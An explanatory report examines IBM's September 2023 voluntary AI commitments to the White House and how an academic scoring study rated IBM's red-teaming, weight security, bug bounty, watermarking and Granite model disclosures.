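# IBM and the White House voluntary AI commitments of September 2023

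## What IBM signed in September 2023

On 12 September 2023 IBM, Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration about how they would test, secure, label and report on their AI models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients met company representatives at the White House that day, as FedScoop reported in *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made nearly the same promises on 21 July. Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the number of signatories to 16.

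In that day's fact sheet, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". It was drafting an executive order on AI at the time and said it would also pursue bipartisan legislation.

IBM sells AI mainly to businesses and governments, much of it through a platform called watsonx. Anyone has been able to download Granite, its own family of generative models, since May 2024. Five days before the signing, IBM (2023) announced the planned release of new models. The company had also been asking for limited regulation. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023), then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 to adopt "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

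IBM seems to have said little on the day itself. FedScoop quoted Palantir, and Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* quoted Adobe, but neither included a comment from IBM. When President Biden signed the executive order at the end of October, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company "proudly supports" the commitments, which "align with our own long-standing practices", according to DBTA's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Create AI Regulations*. If so, IBM had little to change, so it is hard to tell what the pledge added. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future pledges come with progress reports, partly to show whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway. The study divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks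 all 16 signatories' public documents against them, and IBM scored 16 out of 30.

### The eight commitments

IBM's pledge is in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (the September text), a three-page document that groups the promises under safety, security and trust. They are listed below in plain words, with the document's numbering.

Safety:

1. Carry out red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully or fail. Companies promise to use both their own staff and independent experts. The topics include help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
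2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and join or set up a forum for common safety standards.

Security:

3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so companies promise to restrict access to staff who need it, to watch for insider threats and to store the weights securely.
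4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws, through prizes or contests or by extending an existing bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws) to AI systems.

Trust:

5. Help people recognise AI-made sound and images, with a watermark hidden in the content, with provenance data (an attached record of where the content came from), or with both. Companies also promise tools for checking whether their own system made a given item. Text is not covered.
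6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and effects on fairness. Developers often put some of this in a model card, a short public document about a model.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI for problems such as climate change and early cancer detection, and support training for students and workers and public understanding of the technology.

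Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as whether a bug bounty includes AI systems. Others are vague. Commitment 7 has companies "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children", but doesn't indicate what would count. No commitment specifies an amount, so an afternoon of red-teaming and a six-month programme could both pass as red-teaming. Two members of Wang and colleagues' team separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, about 76%. The researchers name the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements.

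Commitment 3 has a gap that matters for a company in IBM's position. It protects model weights only while they remain unreleased, and nothing in the document stops a company from publishing them and making the model open-weight. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the center's Paul Scharre called this "a gaping hole" in the July round. Once weights are public, other people can remove the safeguards. Scharre's example was Meta's Llama 2, which had an uncensored variant online within a day. The September round kept the same wording.

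### What changed between July and September

The September text repeats commitments 3 to 8 word for word from the White House's document for the first seven companies, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (the July text). It changes the opening, the scope clause and the first two commitments, and most of the changes give signatories more leeway.

The July text began with a page-long preface on the duties of AI companies. It described the promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The September text has no preface, so the statement that binding rules should follow no longer appeared in the same document as the promises. This omission has limited significance, since the fact sheet of 12 September still promised an executive order and legislation. The September text keeps only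 a milder phrase, also found in the July text, about advancing "a generative AI legal and policy regime".

The September document replaced the preface with a sentence recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". That suited the second group of signatories, which included a chipmaker (Nvidia) and a supplier of data services (Scale AI). IBM itself has several roles, because it trains models, runs a platform on which customers use them, and helps those customers build products. It could fairly argue that a customer who adapts a Granite model takes on part of the duty to test the result. The document never assigns a duty to a role, so it is unclear how large that part is. Wang and colleagues treat the commitments as essentially the same for all 16 companies and consider that a design flaw. They suggest writing commitments for a specific company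 or a specific layer of the supply chain.

The July signatories also had to give "significant attention" to every red-teaming topic on the list. For IBM's group the duty applies only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible up to a point, since a small model that summarises contracts doesn't need a long investigation into whether it can copy itself onto other machines. But the developer decides what is relevant, and often learns what a model can do only by testing it. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't really decide its use case either. The scoring study's rubric quotes the commitment without the "where relevant" qualifier, so on this one indicator the study measured IBM against the stricter July wording. It gave the point for coverage only to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose red-teaming addressed all the listed areas.

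The last addition, which appears under both red-teaming and information sharing, is that companies act "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". This doesn't change companies' duties under statute, which a voluntary pledge could never have overridden, but it does let confidentiality terms in contracts take precedence over the commitments. Much of what IBM learns about attacks on its models may come from business clients with such terms, which IBM helps to write.

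### Which Granite models the promises cover

The scope clause made the biggest difference for IBM, and here the September text is the more demanding of the two. The clause limits the commitments only where they mention particular models, as commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 do with phrases such as "models in scope". Commitments 2, 7 and 8 apply to a signatory whatever models it makes.

In July the model-specific promises covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described the promises as applying only to the next generation of models. Tim Fist pointed out in the CNAS commentary that they did not cover a new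 model that was only as powerful as GPT-4. IBM's Granite models have never led the industry in general ability, so if IBM had signed the July text, its promises on red-teaming, weights, watermarks and reports would have covered none of its models.

The September text compares new models with the signatory's own best model instead of the industry's. It covers a model if it is "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the company has produced. A Granite model can therefore be much less powerful than GPT-4 and still be covered, as long as it is more powerful overall than all of IBM's earlier models.

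What "current" means is less clear. It could refer to the day of signing, which would fix the bar at IBM's best model of September 2023. Or it could move, so that each new best model raises the bar for the next. An invented example shows how far apart the two readings are. Suppose everyone accepted a single score for general ability, on which IBM's best model at signing had 50 and GPT-4 had 100, and suppose IBM then released four Granite models in this order:

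| Release | Score | July text | September text, bar fixed at signing | September text, moving bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New general flagship | 65 | Out | In | In |
| Small version for laptops | 55 | Out | In | Out |
| Coding specialist, weak at other tasks | 45 | Out | Out | Out |
| Next general flagship | 80 | Out | In | In |

The two readings treat small models differently. With a fixed bar, almost any capable new Granite model would eventually be in scope, because small models keep overtaking the large ones of a few years before. If the bar moves, only models that set a new record count. When IBM releases a generation in several sizes on one day, perhaps only the largest would count, even though most people may download the smaller ones. The specialist coding model is out of scope on either reading because of the word "overall", even if it writes better code, and potentially better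 malicious code, than any other IBM model. A model that only sorts or ranks documents is also out of scope because it isn't generative.

The moving bar is probably the more natural reading of a pledge with no end date, and it fits the idea that uncertainty is greatest for abilities a company has not handled before. A senior official told reporters that the commitments would apply to the next system each company released, according to Blogsia's *Nvidia, Palantir, IBM and more companies join White House AI pledge*, a repost of a Washington Post story. This is some evidence of what the administration meant, but it leaves open whether later releases were covered. Wang and colleagues avoided the question by judging each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, while accepting that other models might also be in scope.

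The July text compared new models with "currently released" ones. The September text compares them with those the company has "produced", and a company can produce a model months before releasing it. If IBM had already finished training the models it announced on 7 September, the best of them arguably set the threshold and so was exempt. The official's remark about the next system released suggests otherwise. Neither text explains how to measure a model's power, so in practice each company decides which of its models are covered.

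### Legal force and expiry

The commitments carry no penalty, and nobody is assigned to check compliance. Axios described them on the day as "not legally binding". Wang and colleagues regard the lack of monitoring as the central design flaw. Apart from the model reports under commitment 6, IBM did not have to tell the public what it had done. The September text does not link the commitments to federal purchasing, though a company that sells to the government may still feel unwritten pressure. Krishna made this point in 2026 about a separate AI order from President Trump, saying that "federal acquisition budgets have a lot of teeth in them", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*.

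The pledge also has no end date. Companies "intend" it to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause does not specify whether state or foreign rules would count, how much overlap is "substantial", or whether a rule on one subject, such as watermarking, would end one commitment or all eight. Because the companies state only an intention, not a promise, a company that changed its mind would not breach the text. Under this wording, a change of president does not end the pledge, and Wang and colleagues note that the later repeal of Biden's executive order left the commitments in place.

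The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, may still be able to enforce the commitments. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, and breaking a public promise can be a form of deception. The law firm Kelley Drye argued this four days after the July announcement, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”*. Company leaders had affirmed published principles at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. It also considers the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting is not a complete defence. State authorities have much the same powers. *Busy Week in AI* (2023),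 from the law firm Proskauer, was more cautious. It noted the lack of any enforcement mechanism and said only that the FTC might investigate a false claim of compliance.

Both firms were writing about the July companies, and the argument is weaker for IBM. Deception ordinarily requires a material claim or promise "likely to mislead reasonable consumers", as the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, summarises the test. IBM's customers are mostly organisations that negotiate contracts, and it would be hard to show that many of them chose Granite because of a White House pledge. But in January 2024 FTC staff wrote that companies selling access to AI models must keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", and gave sales to businesses such as shops, hotels and banks as an example, though the post dealt mostly with privacy and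 data. The scope clause is a bigger obstacle, since IBM could answer most complaints about an untested or undocumented model by arguing that the model was never covered. Krishna's statement that the commitments matched IBM's existing practices might be the better target, because an investigator could check it against what IBM was doing at the time.

Samuel Levine, the FTC's head of consumer protection, was sceptical of leaving AI to self-regulation. In a speech a week after IBM signed, *A Progress Report on Key Priorities, and a Warning on AI Self-Regulation* (Levine, 2023), he argued that self-regulation can work when clear law and an outside enforcer back it. He used online privacy as a warning. In 2000 the FTC asked Congress for a privacy law, and companies hurried to set up their own schemes. The agency dropped the request within eighteen months, and the schemes collapsed. A pledge meant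 as a temporary measure until the government acts faces the same danger if the government never does.

The FTC still applies the legal theory under the new administration, but more narrowly. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, finds that the agency has pulled back from cases about what AI tools might be used for but still pursues false claims about AI products. For example, it approved an order against Workado over accuracy claims for a tool that detects AI-written text. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could have helped users produce fake reviews. The cases that DiResta says the agency still pursues concern specific claims that companies made to sell a product or a business opportunity, and none is based on the White House commitments. IBM would run a real risk if it told customers that a Granite model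 had passed a test that never took place, but the risk looks remote if it quietly did less red-teaming than the September text suggests.

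## Testing Granite and protecting it: commitments 1 to 4

The scoring study by Wang and colleagues is the main outside evidence on whether IBM tests and protects Granite as it promised. They gave IBM 2 of the 12 points for commitments 1 to 4, both for belonging to groups that work on AI safety. IBM got nothing for red-teaming, protecting model weights or rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Several of these zeros reflect information IBM had not published, and its later disclosures would probably raise two of them.

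### How the study scored IBM

Wang and colleagues based each indicator on a phrase in the commitments and wrote criteria for when a company earns the point. Depending on its wording, a commitment has from two indicators (reporting flaws) to seven (public reports), so more detailed commitments count more toward a company's total.

The team accepted as evidence only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports and policies, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more and reviewed the results by hand. When the two scorers disagreed, the whole team decided the score by discussion. They judged IBM on Granite 3.0 as its flagship model.

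A zero means that the team did not find enough public evidence. IBM never promised to publish evidence on commitments 1 to 4, so it could have kept all four and still scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a company may have security reasons for saying little about how it guards its weights. They still think it fair to judge companies that made such prominent promises by what they disclose. The points a company does earn also have a weakness, because they rest on its own account of itself.

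The table shows IBM's 12 scores. The last column is an estimate of what the same criteria would produce with later disclosures included.

| Commitment | Indicator | End of 2024 | With later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal red-teaming | 0 | Probably 0 |
| 1 | External red-teaming | 0 | Could be 1 |
| 1 | Red-teaming of all listed risks | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Sharing information with companies | 1 | Doubtful |
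| 2 | Sharing information with government | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Belonging to a forum on safety standards | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Forum shares sensitive information on risks | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Security practices for model weights | 0 | Probably 1 |
| 3 | Programme to detect insider threats | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Access to weights only for staff who need it | 0 | Could be 1 |
| 4 | Bounty, contest or prize | 0 | Probably 1 |
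| 4 | AI systems in an existing bug bounty | 0 | Probably 0 |

### Red-teaming

IBM had recruited staff volunteers to attack its models, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that this testing covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the criteria for internal red-teaming require. IBM had also worked with an outside firm to red-team Granite but had not described the firm's methods. The point for coverage requires red-teaming of every risk on the White House's list, and the evaluations in IBM's technical report on Granite 3.0 did not meet that requirement.

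IBM's promise to test covered only relevant risks, which may excuse it from checking whether Granite can copy itself. Biological and chemical weapons are harder to call irrelevant, because the worry is that a model will give someone useful information, and text models give people information. Wang and colleagues found no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the Granite 3.0 report.

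The study doesn't seem to have applied the standard for outside red-teaming evenly. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI got the point for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, which took place before any of them released the model they were scored on. IBM had an outside firm test Granite itself but got no point. Its zero is therefore poor evidence that it tested less than the other three did.

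IBM almost certainly did some red-teaming before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues themselves credited it under commitment 6 for publishing red-teaming results in the Granite 3.0 report. In October 2024, IBM also released Granite Guardian, a separate model that detects harmful prompts and answers. IBM drew on internal red-teaming for that model's training data, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*.

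IBM used similar material to train Granite 3.0. Staff in different parts of the world wrote example prompts under seven categories of risk, such as malicious use, discrimination and disinformation. IBM also drew on research into jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It then generated more examples by machine, checked how the trained model behaved and added data where needed. This is training rather than testing, but it suggests which dangers IBM had in mind. IBM did not name weapons of mass destruction or self-copying in any of the seven categories.

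The *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of written answers that IBM gave Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) in 2025, includes test scores for the finished model. IBM tests its models on AttaQ, a set of prompts that IBM Research has published, and scores them in seven areas, where a higher score is better. The version of Granite 3.0 with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) scored from 0.81 for leaks of personal data to 0.87 for deception, and averaged about 0.85. IBM holds back any model that averages less than 0.8.

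IBM usefully sets and discloses a threshold for release, but the threshold is fairly weak. Because it applies to the average, a model could score 0.85 in six areas and only 0.5 in the seventh and still pass. The other areas are explicit content, discrimination, harmful information, violence and substance abuse, so none deals specifically with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or control of physical systems. A fixed set of public prompts is also an easier test than red-teaming, because red-teamers can change their approach when an attack fails. IBM uses both methods. It told Stanford CRFM that staff begin red-teaming early versions of a model during training, and that another round follows before launch.

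In the same answers, IBM names two security firms that it paid to red-team some Granite models before release, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer. Robust Intelligence supplied an automated tool. HiddenLayer's staff manually attacked Granite's vision model, which interprets images, but the study judged Granite's language model. Both firms gave their results to IBM, which doesn't say in its answers what they found or which risks they tested. This should be enough for the external red-teaming point by the standard that the study applied to Cohere, but it is still thin by the study's written criteria, which ask for a description of the outside team's role and activities.

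*Granite trust, safety and security*, published by IBM, is the main public description of testing for newer models and includes instructions for Granite 5.0. IBM attacks its language models with ARES, an open-source red-teaming tool from IBM Research. Some attacks use a single prompt, while others are conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. IBM gives no success rates for these attacks and no list of the risks they cover. Without such a list, IBM's scores for internal red-teaming and for coverage would probably remain zero.

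### Sharing information about risks

IBM earned one of its two points here through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All 16 signatories belonged to the consortium, so this point doesn't distinguish IBM. IBM earned the other point, for sharing information with companies, through its membership in the AI Alliance, which it founded with Meta in December 2023.

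The credit for the AI Alliance looks doubtful by the study's own rules, which require companies to share something that isn't already public, with safety as the main aim. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes the Alliance as a community of more than 140 organisations that supports open innovation and open science. One of its working groups deals with trust and safety, but IBM doesn't mention any private exchange about dangerous capabilities or new attacks. Wang and colleagues denied Inflection the same point because its membership of another group, the Partnership on AI, didn't appear to involve private sharing. They denied it to Adobe for a similar reason.

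IBM's scores on this commitment are also hard to reconcile. One point is for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information on risks. Wang and colleagues didn't give IBM that point, and their explanation mentions only the government consortium. If members of the AI Alliance exchange confidential warnings, IBM may have deserved the point as well. Otherwise, its score should be 1 of 4 instead of 2.

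However, the rule that shared information must be non-public comes from the researchers, not the White House. Companies committed to work toward sharing information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards, and the text doesn't exclude public sharing. IBM publishes test prompts, guardrail models and a red-teaming tool that any rival can use. The stricter rule makes sense because a company that discovers how to break many models at once should warn the other developers before it tells everyone, and because public documents already count under commitment 6. But the rule excludes much of what a company that works in the open can share.

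The zero for sharing with government is better supported, because IBM has largely confirmed it. IBM told Stanford CRFM in 2025 that it did not coordinate with any government body or AI safety institute on evaluating Granite after development. It pointed instead to its comments on proposed regulations and its testimony to Congress. The study doesn't count testimony, because it is neither ongoing nor initiated by the company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got this point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

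### Protecting weights that IBM will publish

IBM releases Granite's weights under a licence that lets people modify them and use them commercially. Commitment 3 covers weights only until they are released, so for Granite it matters mainly while a model is in training or awaiting launch. That period can still last months, since IBM trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0 for 120 days.

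A thief who copied a finished model shortly before release would mostly gain early access to a model that was about to become free. Stealing a model that had failed IBM's safety threshold would be more serious, because IBM should keep that model private until it has fixed the problem, and the theft could make the unsafe version public. Tampering would also be more serious, because someone with access could alter a model before release and IBM would then distribute the altered version itself.

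Wang and colleagues gave IBM 0 of 3 for weight security, noting that the company sells security services to clients but hadn't clearly said that it used the same practices in training Granite. This is a fair reason to withhold the points. However, they made no allowance for companies that publish their weights, even though they gave full marks for watermarking by default to companies whose flagship models don't generate audio or images. Meta, which also releases its weights, scored zero too.

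Most companies scored zero on this commitment, whichever of the study's two scores for Palantir is used. Palantir has no points in the text but all three in the detailed tables, so the study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another.

In 2025 IBM filled part of the gap by telling Stanford CRFM that it trains Granite on its own supercomputer, Blue Vela, then keeps the model on an internal data platform until release. Both have access controls, and the platform also keeps an audit trail. This would probably earn the point for security practices around weights. It might also earn the point for limiting access to staff who need it, though IBM didn't explain who gets access. IBM didn't mention a programme for detecting insider threats in that answer. It also sends the weights to commercial partners about a week before a launch so that they can offer the model on the first day.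 Seven partners had received this early access, and their security also matters during that week.

The outside auditor Schellman certified IBM's management of Granite under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Both authors work for IBM. The process took less than three months and covered policies, data practices and technical safeguards, and the auditor found no breaches of the standard. The certification applies to the management system behind the models, although TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* described the models themselves as certified. The certificate is good evidence that IBM has procedures and follows them, but much weaker evidence of how Granite behaves under attack. It probably wouldn't change any of the scores by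 itself, because Gauthier and Leist don't specify which protections for model weights the auditor checked.

Once the weights are public, forgery becomes a bigger concern than theft. Someone could upload a Granite model with a hidden flaw and pass it off as IBM's. To guard against this, IBM now signs its model files and publishes the signature with the model. Users can run a short program to confirm that the signature is IBM's and that nobody has changed the files since they were signed. From Granite 5.0 onwards, the check relies on a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a company that verifies identities online. For earlier models, it relies on an IBM email identity.

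IBM still calls signing experimental, and signing protects only people who check the signature. It can't stop anyone from openly retraining Granite to remove its safeguards. None of the study's indicators covers signing, so IBM would get no points for it. But signing may be more useful to people who download Granite than secrecy before release.

### Paying outsiders to find flaws

IBM's own documents support its score of 0 of 2 for commitment 4. In March 2025, IBM's general policy on reporting security flaws still stated that the company did not take part in a bug bounty programme. People who reported a flaw could get public credit but no money. The March version did add legal protection for researchers acting in good faith.

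It was also unclear whether this policy applied to Granite's answers. IBM told Stanford CRFM that people could report harmful answers that came up in permitted use of an IBM product, but not those that resulted from a deliberate attack. The policy itself mentions only exploitable security vulnerabilities. Someone who had tricked Granite into giving dangerous instructions would have had little reason to think IBM wanted a report.

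IBM has since announced a paid programme for Granite with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. IBM offers up to $100,000 in total for successful jailbreaks. It plans to turn the reports into training data for Granite. This will help later versions but can't repair copies people have already downloaded. IBM had planned the launch for summer 2025, and on 26 September of that year it amended its general policy to say that some teams may set up limited award programmes.

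HackerOne describes the programme as inviting "select researchers", who at launch must attack Granite with Granite Guardian switched on. IBM reasons that businesses should run Granite this way, and that finding attacks the guardrail already stops is of little use. It reports that jailbreaks succeed only 0.03% of the time against the two models together on HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. But Guardian is a separate model, and anyone who downloads Granite can run it without Guardian. A person looking for harmful output would presumably do that, and the bounty as announced doesn't pay researchers to test how easily Granite alone produces it.

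The programme would probably still earn IBM the point for establishing a bounty, since Wang and colleagues gave that point to Anthropic for an invitation-only programme and to Inflection for a closed pilot. IBM would probably still miss the point for adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty because, like Inflection, it had no paid programme to extend. IBM would then score 1 of 2, even though a company can fulfil the commitment by doing either one.

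## Labelling AI content and reporting on models: commitments 5 to 8

Wang and colleagues gave IBM 14 of the 18 points for commitments 5 to 8, compared with 2 of 12 for the first four. The six points for public reporting have the most evidence behind them. IBM got another four by default for labelling AI-made sound and images, because its flagship model produces neither.

### Watermarks and provenance data

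Under commitment 5, companies agree to add watermarks or provenance data to audio and visual content from their publicly available models, and to develop a tool that recognises content made by their own systems. The label should identify the model or service but doesn't have to identify the user. Companies also agree to work with each other and with standards bodies on a common technical framework.

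The commitment does not cover text, which is all that Granite 3.0 produces. It also excludes content that people can readily tell apart from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as AI-made, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The White House text applies the labelling duty only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and sets no deadline for developing one. A company could therefore release several image generators before developing a watermark without clearly breaking the promise.

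IBM scored 4 out of 4 on commitment 5 by default, so the score is not evidence that it has developed a watermark. Only 8 of the 16 signatories develop models that generate audio or images, and those eight averaged about 84%. The default points given to the other signatories help explain why commitment 5 has the highest average of all the commitments, at 92%.

Three of IBM's four default points are reasonable, since a company with no AI-generated images or audio has nothing to label or detect. The fourth is more generous because it is for working with industry peers and standards bodies, a part of the commitment that applies to every signatory, whatever its models produce. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a widely used standard for provenance data.

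IBM reported in February 2025 that in July 2024 it had helped create and test the Data Provenance Standards with the Data & Trust Alliance and 18 other businesses. The standards describe where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for, which can help developers choose training data. They don't help viewers tell whether a photograph is real.

A Granite model that generated speech or images would not necessarily trigger the labelling duty either. The September text covers only models that are more powerful overall than IBM's best existing model, and a small speech generator probably wouldn't be. The duty would clearly apply if IBM's next model to pass that threshold could itself generate audio or images. Models that only transcribe speech or describe images don't trigger it, because their output is text.

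### What IBM disclosed about Granite 3.0

On commitment 6, which calls for a public report on every significant new model in scope, IBM scored 6 of 7 points, the same as Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Only Anthropic scored all 7, and the average was 64%.

IBM spreads the information over several documents. Its technical report on Granite 3.0 covers the model's capabilities, risks to society and red-teaming results. The model card describes the model's limitations and lists suitable uses, such as summarising and classifying text. For unsuitable uses, Wang and colleagues relied on restrictions in the service descriptions for IBM's cloud. That is a weak basis for the point, because anyone can download Granite and run it elsewhere, and those users have little reason to read the terms of a cloud service they don't use.

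Some of these points are also easy to earn. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. To earn the point for limitations, a company had to report limitations specific to the model rather than to AI in general, but Google did this with a short section at the end of its technical report. The scores show that IBM addressed a subject, but they are little guide to how well it did so.

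IBM had published some safety evaluations, but Wang and colleagues did not give it the point for them because the technical report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point.

This criterion seems stricter than the commitment, which asks companies to report the safety evaluations they "conducted". If IBM never tested whether Granite could help someone build a weapon, it had no results to publish, and the failure belongs under commitment 1. If it did run such tests, the commitment allows it to withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. IBM could still have told readers whether it ran them. Wang and colleagues may also have applied the criterion unevenly, since their explanation for Google's point mentions evaluations of "potential misuse" but not weapons of mass destruction.

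IBM earned the point for reporting adversarial tests despite scoring zero for red-teaming, because the reporting point required only published results. The red-teaming points depended on the breadth of a company's tests and the role of outside experts, and IBM did not show that its tests were broad enough. Amazon and Google earned the point for internal red-teaming but missed the reporting point because they described their methods without giving results. Only IBM, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI earned the reporting point.

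In the last sentence of commitment 1, companies promise to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the reports required by commitment 6. The study doesn't score this reporting duty separately. IBM otherwise owed the public no evidence on the first four commitments. Because the promise covers procedures as well as results, it also makes IBM's silence about how its outside firm tested Granite harder to excuse.

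### The Responsible Use Guide and later disclosures

In October 2024 IBM also published a Responsible Use Guide for Granite. IBM says the guide discusses the safety choices developers face, ways to classify and reduce risks, and the energy needed to run the models. It divides IBM's process into four steps: preparing data, training the model and aligning its behaviour, evaluating it and screening for vulnerabilities, and improving it in response to feedback.

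A business that plans to build on Granite can use the guide to see how IBM makes its models and what the business should check for itself. But the guide can only supplement a technical report, not replace one, because it describes a general process and commitment 6 calls for findings about each significant new model.

IBM has since released information about the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a format that software can read, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. IBM describes this as a first step toward a full bill of materials for AI, a structured list of what went into a model. Customers can use the files to compare models and check them against their own safety and security policies. The format should make gaps easier to find, though it doesn't add any missing safety tests.

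### IBM's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates AI developers on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score ever recorded in the index, while the average across 13 companies was 40.69. IBM was 23 points ahead of the next company, according to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*.

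The index has 100 indicators in three groups. The first covers the resources used to build a model, including training data, computing power and energy. The second covers the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the developer tested it. The third covers what happens after release, such as the rules for users and the model's effects on society. IBM disclosed enough to earn six indicators that no other company earned.

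The index awards points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is safe. For example, one indicator asks which customer data a developer used for training. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it doesn't use customers' prompts from watsonx to train Granite, and it got the point. A company that did train on such prompts could presumably also earn the point by naming its main sources. Wan and colleagues found that no company, IBM included, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Such overlap can raise a model's score because the answers may have been in its training data.

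Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM as one of seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index, while researchers compiled the information for the other six. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher. IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024, according to a Nemko Digital blog post, *the transparency divergence in ai*. The two years' scores aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 index has new indicators and stricter standards for some old ones. But the average fell from 58 to about 41 over the same period, so a more lenient test can't explain IBM's rise.

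The index's criteria go far beyond the White House commitments. Amazon and Google matched IBM's 6 out of 7 on commitment 6, yet both were in a middle group that averaged 36 on the index. The newer models and the later date may explain part of the gap. But the commitments don't require companies to disclose their training data, computing power or energy use, and IBM went well beyond its pledge in these areas.

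IBM had commercial reasons to do so. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may need to know what is in a model before they rely on it. Publishing the weights doesn't seem to explain the high score by itself, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also had open flagship models and averaged only 30. The index isn't fully independent confirmation of the scoring study, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and the study borrowed its approach from an earlier edition of the index.

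### Research on social risks

IBM earned 2 of 4 points on commitment 7, one for publishing AI safety research and one for privacy research, which includes the AI Privacy Toolkit, a set of free tools for developers.

IBM did not earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team. A company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. IBM sells a product that helps customers govern their AI, but this doesn't show how much power its own staff have. Only Google and Inflection earned this point. IBM also did not earn the point for protecting children, which 11 of the 16 companies earned. IBM has no large social network to police, but Amazon earned the point for working with Thorn, a child-protection charity, on ways to make generative AI harder to misuse. A company that makes general-purpose models could do something similar.

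The study's indicators leave out research on bias, which is one of IBM's strengths. The heading of commitment 7 mentions research on bias and discrimination, but none of the four indicators covers it, and Wang and colleagues did not count Adobe's fairness research as safety research. IBM has developed several methods for reducing bias and has released free tools for trustworthy AI since 2018. That work fits the commitment well, although much of it may have happened without the pledge.

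### Public benefit and the promise to train two million people

On commitment 8, IBM earned 2 of 3 points, and no company scored higher. One point was for donating $30 million worth of technology and services to improve water management. The donation addresses a serious problem but doesn't necessarily involve "frontier AI systems", which the commitment concerns. No signatory, including IBM, earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

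The remaining point was for training. On 18 September 2023, six days after signing the commitments, IBM (2023) promised to train two million people in AI by the end of 2026, with a focus on underrepresented communities. Wang and colleagues credited the programme while it was still far from that target. By IBM's own count, it had trained half a million people by the end of 2024.

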